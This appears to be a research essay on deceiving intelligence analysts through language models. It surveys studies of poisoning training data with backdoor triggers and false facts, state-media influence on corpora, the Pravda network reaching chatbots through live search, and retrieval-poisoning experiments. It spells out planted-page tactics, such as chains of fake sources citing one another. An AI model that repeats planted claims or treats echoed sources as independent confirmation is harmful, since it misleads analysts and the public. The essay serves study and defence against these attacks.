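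DFRLab misleadingly cites this study as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The answers turned to gibberish, which any analyst would notice, and only when the prompt contained the trigger. The largest model in the study was also about one-thirtieth the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested. And a trigger is unusually easy to teach because no other page on the web contradicts it, whereas genuine pages would contradict a false claim about a country's army. Planting 250 documents may implant a geopolitical belief if the subject is obscure enough, but this experiment does not show that.

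### What it takes to implant a false claim

A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tried to change what models assert even when no trigger is present. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. The planted conversations consistently favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, claiming, for example, that California is larger than Texas. After assistant training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did.

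Planting 0.1% of a dataset is a lot of work, since it means a billion tokens in every trillion. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could do it through Wikipedia alone, which supplied 4.3% of the training data for the open model they were imitating. But Graf and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. Even an attacker who rewrote all of Wikipedia would fall short of 0.1%, unless the developer gave Wikipedia extra weight.

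Smaller amounts of false material can still have some effect. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a test on vaccines, 2,000 false articles produced a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This modest change would be hard to notice, because the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks.

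Graf and colleagues also trained poisoned models, with more reassuring results. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before assistant training, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 0.1% poisoned data chose the planted favourite 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Assistant training cut that difference from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept under 15%.

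The two teams disagree about whether assistant training removes a planted preference. They used different models and assistant training, and Zhang and colleagues' models were larger, so neither result settles what would happen in a commercial model hundreds of times bigger.

True pages offer some protection as well. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments in which each problem appeared in the training data twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answers 59% of the weight. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a pattern the model could learn moved the correct answers' share from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it. A propaganda campaign would presumably resemble the patterned errors, because it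 repeats the same story.

### How deep can an implanted belief go?

A planted claim is more useful to a deceiver if the model also applies it to related questions and defends it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would do this with 24 false facts. For each fact, they had a language model write news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages.

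The trained models used most of the false facts in related tasks. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F could repeat the error when writing code for a smart oven. The models usually stuck to the falsehood when the researchers warned them that they had been trained on something false, and when a second model argued against it for four turns. They more readily abandoned claims that contradicted basic science, such as a wrong law of gravity.

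The most plausible falsehoods were also the hardest to detect from a model's internal activity. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues looked for a pattern of activity that would separate implanted false facts from true statements. The pattern they found identified most of the false facts but missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. One invented event was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. This resembles the sort of claim a deceiver would plant, because it is recent and plausible, and nothing in the model's training data contradicts it.

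However, half the text in that training run supported one claim, and the run took place after the model had finished its main training. A web campaign could not easily match those conditions, so although the study shows how firmly training can fix a false claim in a model, it does not show how easily an outsider could implant one.

Training a model on a falsehood seems to instill it more deeply than putting it in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact with models given such facts in the prompt. The prompted models abandoned the false facts more easily when challenged over several turns, even after special training to accept claims in the prompt.

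Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used a real rumour about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 faced charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts turned this into a claim of more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

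Models trained on the false posts claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral text. The claim was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a check for that figure would have missed the other eight. An analyst might catch a wrong number by looking it up, but would find it harder to notice that a whole briefing is based on a wrong account of what caused the fires.

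A model that repeats a falsehood does not always act on it. In another test, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capital cities, then ran games that used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the right city from eight. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the training increased the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

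### State media in the training data

Some governments publish so much that their text reaches training data whether or not they intend it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese state media with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open dataset that draws on Common Crawl. They found that 3.1 million documents in the dataset, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with state media. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

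Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

Commercial models are harder to study because their training data is secret. They could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive state-media phrases, so their training data probably included some state media. When Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Part of that difference may come from ordinary Chinese writing, which could be more favourable to China than English writing even without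 state control. The researchers think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. It also affects the tone of answers rather than introducing a specific false report, but a small bias in how a model describes a government could affect many assessments without anyone thinking to check for it.

Languages with little text online are more exposed to planted material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media supply as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. An intelligence service may have few analysts who read such a language, so it may rely more on a model to read it.

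### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab looked for deliberate propaganda, first in Common Crawl's web archive and then in a model. It focused mainly on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish Russian propaganda in huge quantities. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and had archived roughly 40,000 English-language pieces by November 2025. Even if a single monthly crawl had held all 40,000, they would have made up only about 0.002% of it.

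To find out what a model had memorised, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could supply the rest. Memorised text is easier to extract from a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant. This model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before Pravda published most of its pages, so the audit could not test whether Pravda had affected any model. Searches that lead chatbots to cite Pravda pages are not evidence of an effect on training either, since the chatbots may have learned nothing from those pages in training.

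Older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages from the training data, or they may have appeared there too rarely for the model to memorise them.

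A technical accident protected models from much of a Chinese campaign. Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media under other names. Their web pages load the article text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so every Glassbridge page that DFRLab checked had been saved without its article. Common Crawl did capture press releases on the same sites, and the model completed one from CGTN, a Chinese state television channel, almost word for word.

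DFRLab concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised". That is fair if it means one model had memorised some state propaganda. DFRLab does not report that the model repeated the laboratory story when asked an ordinary question, and other websites may have copied the RT article, so the model did not necessarily learn it from Common Crawl. DFRLab also considers it almost certain that the Pravda pages will skew future models' answers. This is plausible, given that Alber and colleagues saw an effect from an even smaller share of false text. But their false text concentrated on medicine, while Pravda's pages cover all world news and still have to pass the developers' filters.

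### Can developers keep it out?

The obvious defence is to block known propaganda sites, and some developers do. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose makers excluded sites on public and private lists of disinformation sources. They also removed Russian-language pages on certain political topics, because Russian law punishes people who publish opposing views, which makes the published record one-sided.

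Blocklists work less well once other people have copied the text. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the material. Filters for bad writing do not help much either, because a false claim in fluent English has none of the faults they detect, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main article and comparing successive crawls of a page to find newly added text. These measures would make it harder to plant text on other people's sites, but they would not stop a government from planting it on sites it owns.

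### Does a poisoned model need full retraining?

Several experiments suggest that the effects of harmful content in a model's parameters can be reduced without a full retrain, although DFRLab claims that "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, ordinary assistant training removed most of the planted preference. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) flipped over 55% of a model's answers with heavy doses of misinformation, then reversed up to 56.8% of the damage by patching, a technique that replaces some of a model's internal values while it runs.

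Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiments are the most direct test. Further training on text that did not mention the affected countries increased the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. After training on the true capitals, however, the models preferred the right city in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

Correction did not always restore the models' decisions. In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. After correction, these models found the right city on the board only 10.8% of the time, worse than the 12.5% expected by chance, while models that had never been poisoned scored 88.4% after the same correction. In a second version, the false statements appeared beside the true ones, and the corrected models scored 82.7%. This version is closer to a web campaign, which can add pages but can rarely remove the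 genuine ones.

A developer can also check what a model writes without changing the model. Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the check as nearly immediate. The check requires trusted reference data, which nobody has for a foreign government's intentions.

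DFRLab's claim is therefore too strong, although a complete repair may be difficult. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that later training often suppresses unwanted knowledge without removing it. Most of these remedies also require someone to know which claim is false, but if the deception has succeeded, nobody has noticed it. Full retraining has the same weakness, because the new model will learn from the planted pages again unless the developer finds and removes them.

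### Which deceptions could use this route

Training data is a poor channel for a lie about when or where an attack will come. Garbo's message of 9 June 1944 reached Hitler in time to stop troops that had received their orders the day before. A false date on a web page might take a year or more to reach an analyst through a model's training, and by then the real plan would probably have changed. If the deceiver found that the story had not got through, a revised version would have to wait for another model to be trained.

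Planting material on the web is better suited to influencing background beliefs that change slowly. A government might want foreign analysts to think that a militia acts independently of it, that one of its missiles has a shorter range than it really does, or that its army exercises near a certain border every autumn. Such claims can stay useful for years, and analysts may not check them because they seem to be common knowledge. The experiments suggest that a model is most likely to learn a claim if it is plausible, many documents repeat it consistently, and few genuine pages contradict it.

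A false background belief could still help hide the date of an attack. If a model has learned the false claim that the army exercises near the border every autumn, and analysts believe it too, both may interpret accurate reports of cancelled leave, extra fuel and new tents as signs of another exercise.

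## Can planted web pages change what a model finds and reports?

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a planted page can reach their users as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Training, by contrast, is too slow to spread a lie about next month's attack in time. Researchers have found commercial chatbots repeating falsehoods from planted pages. They disagree about how often this happens, largely because they asked the chatbots different kinds of questions.

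### From a question to a cited answer

The simplest retrieval software works on a fixed collection of documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An encoder program turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software encodes it too, scores every document by how closely its numbers match the question's, and gives the model the few highest-scoring documents. The model writes its answer from those.

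*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots search the open web in a loop. The model reads the question and writes its own search query. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and sometimes the full text. The model then searches again or writes its answer, usually citing some of the pages with links. An analyst who asks what an army keeps at a certain base may get an answer based on the results of a third query that the analyst never saw.

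A model's citations are an imperfect record of the sources behind its answers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research on Google's AI search summaries, which found that the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims.

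Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted text to work. The software has to retrieve it for the target question, and once retrieved, it has to lead the model to the false answer. A persuasive page that never ranks has no effect, and neither does a high-ranking page that doesn't address the question. (Retrieved pages can also carry hidden instructions to the model, which is a separate security problem.)

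All of this can happen within days because nobody has to retrain the model. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* on 6 March 2025. The audit quotes a chatbot citing an article dated 20 February, so the article had reached the chatbot within two weeks. Corrections can also be quick. After NPR showed Microsoft some queries that its search summaries had got wrong, those queries stopped producing summaries.

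### The Pravda network

The article came from the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites that DFRLab searched for in training archives. The network started in April 2022, and by early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

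Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network was probably meant for AI models, which would make it a case of LLM grooming. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim is weak evidence of what the network's owners intend, since he was promoting his own methods. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

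There is better evidence of intent for a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents, dating from 2023 to 2026, according to InternetUA's summary of the investigation (2026). They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-like reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. The German plan called for about 200,000 pages. For Armenia, the agency planned a site with false information about the prime minister and other politicians. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before a hosting company blocked them. Because the plans were proposals to a paying client, they are weak evidence of what worked.

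### Why NewsGuard found 33% and a later study 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, and a "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for details. A "malign" prompt was designed to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim as fact or with only a caveat urging caution.

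One prompt was a question about why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had.

About seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five covered details found only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to the Pravda network, and only four of those used the link to support the falsehood.

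Differences in prompt wording and scoring probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot toward the false claim, while Alyukov and colleagues always asked whether it was true. They also counted only answers that confirmed the claim, so repeating it with a caveat might count against a chatbot in NewsGuard's study but not in theirs. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its results for each prompt style, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference mattered.

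The timing of the tests may also matter. Five of the false claims had appeared in a widely read report weeks before the second test, giving fact-checkers and developers time to respond. In a small retest published that November by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checkers.

NewsGuard's headline also attributes more to the Pravda network than its figures support. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. The two chatbots that never cite sources could not have given all of those 95. In the later study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. The chatbots may have found the same stories at the outlets the network copies from, or they may have accepted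 the question's premise.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda links appeared because of data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. The three broad questions produced no links, the five NewsGuard questions produced 14, and the five very specific ones produced 20. One specific question, which an analyst might well ask, was whether Odesa had NATO military facilities, mercenaries, officers and instructors. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers.

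They argue that this pattern is evidence against LLM grooming. If the network were targeting voids, they say, it would concentrate on obscure subjects, but it translates whatever pro-Kremlin outlets publish, including stories that Western media cover heavily.

The contrast between grooming and data voids seems overdrawn, insofar as grooming is what a publisher is trying to do and data voids are the conditions in which it works. A careless mass operation can fill voids by accident, and a more careful one could look for them, as Alyukov and colleagues concede. Their test provides little evidence about training, because the links came from live searches. It does show that chatbots that handle a famous falsehood well can depend on a propaganda site for an obscure one.

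### What later audits counted

In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine. Each topic had three phrasings in each of five languages, for a total of 300 answers. Eighteen percent of the answers cited a source attributable to the Russian state. That share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, but differed little between languages. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

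The ISD study counted sources, so its figure may include answers that cite RT to refute it. Studies that define the sources more broadly find higher rates. A study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Neither figure measures the share of users whom a chatbot misled.

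The Decoder reports that a later NewsGuard audit found false information in 35% of answers, nearly double the rate a year before, and that NewsGuard blamed the chatbots' growing use of live web searches. The results were better when NewsGuard repeated the exercise with NPR in July 2026. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. About three-quarters of the answers counted as debunks, which meant they challenged the claim at the start, assessed the premise or its sources correctly and reached the right conclusion.

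NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison most other audits lack. It counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by that standard, although the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. An analyst who switched from a chatbot to a search engine would not necessarily be safer.

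GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on known data voids in the same summer, and the results were much worse. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and roughly 70% of them repeated the claim. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about a fifth of all its answers.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not, but Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture and state media had repeated it. Mistral answered yes without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Asked eight times, Mistral gave eight different answers, ranging from saying that no evidence supported the claim to stating flatly that the village had fallen.

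The think tank Demos tested material from a single operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and that another 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source. According to InternetUA, 52% rebutted the claims outright. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories, and that citations of junk sites don't prove that Russia built those sites for AI models. The second objection is sound. Miller notes that 98% of the pages Demos audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text, but any site that sets no rules for crawlers allows that by default.

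### Experiments with planted passages

In experiments, researchers can measure the effect of a planted page by comparing the chatbot's answers with and without it. Audits can't isolate that effect because nobody knows what the chatbot would have answered without the page.

Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million. On one set of ordinary factual questions, the models gave the planted answer 97% of the time. That result made the attack famous, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the handful that the software retrieves. The millions of documents that never reach the model hardly matter. An attacker can easily get that majority in a void, where there may be no correct texts to outnumber.

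Later tests used search agents. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a single unreliable website among the search results misled an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5% of one set of cases. Newer models do better on average, but they vary widely. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 13 of them on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced up to three of the top search results with fabricated pages promoting a product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. The attack's overall success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

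The type of fabrication mattered almost as much as the model. A single page that imitated an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Three pages that seemed to come from independent sources succeeded 24.8% of the time. The success rate was 37.2% for a chain in which a review cited the false authority and a forum post cited both. Adding distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating one source did not, and the position of the planted pages in the list made little difference. When the chain failed, the answer still moved noticeably toward the false claim in 15% of cases.

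Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, so their figures leave out the work of getting them there. But at least seven of the ten results were still genuine. That may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product while its successor sometimes presented false claims as true in GDI's voids, although the two studies measured different things.

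#### Defences

When Chen and colleagues prompted three of the models to check sources and compare them with one another, the success rate fell, but not to zero. Running the models inside OpenClaw, a popular agent program, protected two of them but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to fake institutions.

Blocking known propaganda sites did little to stop Claude from agreeing with false claims in GDI's test. Excluding 191 sites cut the number of answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to be meaningful. The claims had presumably spread to sites that were not on the list.

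A model can also reject true information. In a side test on software add-ons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real product, in eight of ten cases where the researchers had planted nothing. The same error would harm an analyst's work, because a model could reject a true report on an obscure local site that looks much like a planted one. An adversary who could not get a model to accept false reports might instead try to make it dismiss true ones.

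### Do models weigh who published a page?

A page is retrieved because it is relevant to the query. It is harder to test whether the model then gives more weight to a ministry or a newspaper than to an anonymous post, because reputable sources also tend to publish more plausible claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the effect of the source from that of plausibility by giving models conflicting facts that are equally plausible and varying only the source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the credibility of the pages a chatbot cites from whether its answer follows from them, which is useful because an answer can accurately report a planted page.

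Models sometimes assess their sources, but unreliably, even when they have the information they need. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes chatbots that used Pravda content without mentioning the network's links to Russia, although their own source lists included reports that proved those links. A July 2025 article quoted by Mind Matters says that models can explain what the Pravda network is and still fail to apply that knowledge when they process one of its pages. Of the 30 answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues that linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim, only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation, and ten presented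 it as one side of "conflicting reports".

The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that models rightly discount a source that repeats itself, but that many treat agreement among several apparently separate sources as independent confirmation. German intelligence made the same mistake with the double agents Garbo, Brutus and Tate, who were all controlled by the British.

### A bombed monastery and a fenced compound

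In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked chatbots the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot corrected the premise, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. The monastery is a World Heritage Site, so a search on the attack would presumably return plenty of genuine reporting. Three more planted pages would have to compete with that reporting for a place in the results, and any that appeared would sit beside accounts that contradicted them.

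Suppose an analyst asks a model what an army keeps in a fenced compound outside a small provincial town. The compound holds missiles, but the web has almost nothing about it except an old local-history page that mentions a warehouse and a map that doesn't label it. An adversary has planted a local news item, a contractor's notice and a forum post that all describe a disused fuel depot. The model's search returns all five pages. Only the planted ones answer the question, they agree with one another, and the other two don't contradict them.

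A careful model might report that it found three minor sources and could not confirm them, much as Claude did with Volnoye, while a less careful one would state that the compound is a disused fuel depot and cite all three. Even the careful model's caveat can be lost when someone summarises the answer. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, and its caveats did not appear until the sixth paragraph. Anyone who condensed that answer into one sentence of a draft would probably have left them out.

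The analyst can check satellite images and would reject a story that they plainly contradict. A story that explains the images would be harder to reject. For example, planted pages could call the site a fuel depot, since fuel depots also have fences, guards and heavy lorries.

Analysts often ask questions like the one about the compound, because widely reported facts don't require an intelligence service. They ask about minor sites, individual units, local officials and villages that changed hands yesterday, often in languages with little text online. Such queries are a large part of an analyst's job. Google objected to NPR's test on the grounds that they are rare and not representative of normal use, which is a fair point about the public. Alyukov and colleagues similarly say ordinary users will seldom meet this material, because they would have to ask a highly specific question about a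 poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail, but analysts routinely ask such questions.

A hostile government can also make the deception easier by censoring local reporting and photographs of a military site, which removes the genuine pages that would have competed with its planted ones.

### Propaganda and a deception aimed at one assessment

Almost all of the field evidence concerns propaganda aimed at the public. The Pravda network publishes all its material openly, and its owners may be content if a few more people come to distrust Ukraine. They can tolerate exposure because they can register new sites faster than anyone can list them.

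Someone trying to change one assessment might need only a few pages on a subject that only specialists look up, provided the pages appeared before the analyst asked and led to a decision the deceiver wanted. Publishing many pages would be a liability, since it attracts the attention of people like NewsGuard's researchers. The deceiver could also put the analyst's likely question to the same commercial chatbot and revise the pages until it gave the desired answer, though Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye suggest that one try would not be enough.

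The audits would probably miss a deception of this kind. NewsGuard's 15 claims and the 15 in NPR's test had already been exposed as false, and GDI began with claims it could trace to Kremlin-aligned sites. If three pages about a fenced compound misled an analyst last year and nobody noticed, they would not be on any auditor's list.

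## Can false reports enter an agency's own files and reach its model?

Running a model on a classified network keeps planted web pages away from it, but the model can still read whatever the agency has collected. Investigators have documented in detail how intelligence services filed false reports as genuine ones. Nobody has publicly documented a language model passing such a report to an analyst, so how a model might do this has to be inferred from how retrieval works.

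*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) argues that an adversary may not need to break into a system, because it can be enough to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to take it in. The study, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, draws its four main cases from a Microsoft chatbot; Wikipedia and an image dataset; the Pravda network; and medical research data. None of them involves an intelligence service's secret files, but the argument applies to those files at least as well, because a service actively seeks secret reports and sometimes pays for them.

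### Ways into the files

An enemy can send false reports through a double agent, as the British did with Garbo. Other sources, whom intelligence officers call fabricators, invent reports for money, asylum or political reasons, with no enemy service behind them. Retrieval software cannot tell either from an honest source by relevance alone, because handlers write up all their reports in the same format.

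An enemy can also transmit a false message for the other side to intercept. The interceptor then files it with an accurate record of the time, the frequency and the transmitter's location.

Staged activity under a satellite works in a similar way. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a Swiss defence study, notes that a propagandist can either stage a scene or edit the photograph, and gives an example of each from the First World War. The staged picture shows suspiciously relaxed British soldiers in a captured German trench, and the edited one, of Australian troops, has a doctored sky. Software that looks for signs of editing or AI generation might catch edited photographs, but it would pass a satellite photograph of dummy missiles because the photograph is genuine. A model that searches only text would have only the imagery analyst's sentence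 about "six launchers" and could not check it against the photograph.

Some military tools take in sensor readings directly. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank paper on military AI, lists spoofed sensor data as one way to make such a tool misidentify a target or misjudge a situation. It bases the list on failures seen in experiments.

False information can also arrive in forged documents and in reports from allies, and these two routes often overlap. An ally usually conceals its source's identity, so the receiving agency may be unable to check the source independently. Intruders who get into an agency's computers could also change records already stored there.

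### Curveball's hundred reports

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, told Germany's intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, according to Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*. The presidential commission that investigated American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction tells the story in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

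The German service held Curveball and questioned him. It would not let American officers question him because, it said, he refused to speak to Americans. It also told them that he spoke no English. The service passed what it learned from him to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT issued almost 100 reports based on what Curveball had said.

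A Defense Department officer working with the CIA met Curveball once, in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have survived an accident with a biological agent, and the officer wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to one or vaccinated against it. The results were inconclusive. Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English.

Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. It considered itself a "conduit" and left that judgment to the analysts who read the reports. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. But that did not show he had witnessed what he described, and they could not question him.

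#### From "could have" to "has"

The analysts' language became firmer over the next two years. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three of these agents. Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment by the US agencies, concluded with "high confidence" that it had them.

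Curveball remained the main source. Three other people had supplied one report each on mobile facilities, and analysts thought these reports corroborated his account. One of the three later recanted. Another, who had come through an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a warning notice about him in May 2002, but it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. By July they were using the report again.

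The estimate attributed its information about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", so readers could not tell that nearly all the reporting came from one man. It also called him "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically possible, but a reader would have thought they meant he was reliable. The commission found a similar problem in the President's daily intelligence briefing, where repeated reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source. Curveball also influenced assessments of matters on which he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

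#### The wall and the warnings

In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. American analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. Iraq had fooled them before the 1991 Gulf War and they were determined not to underestimate it again, so their fear of deception helped keep them from rejecting a false report.

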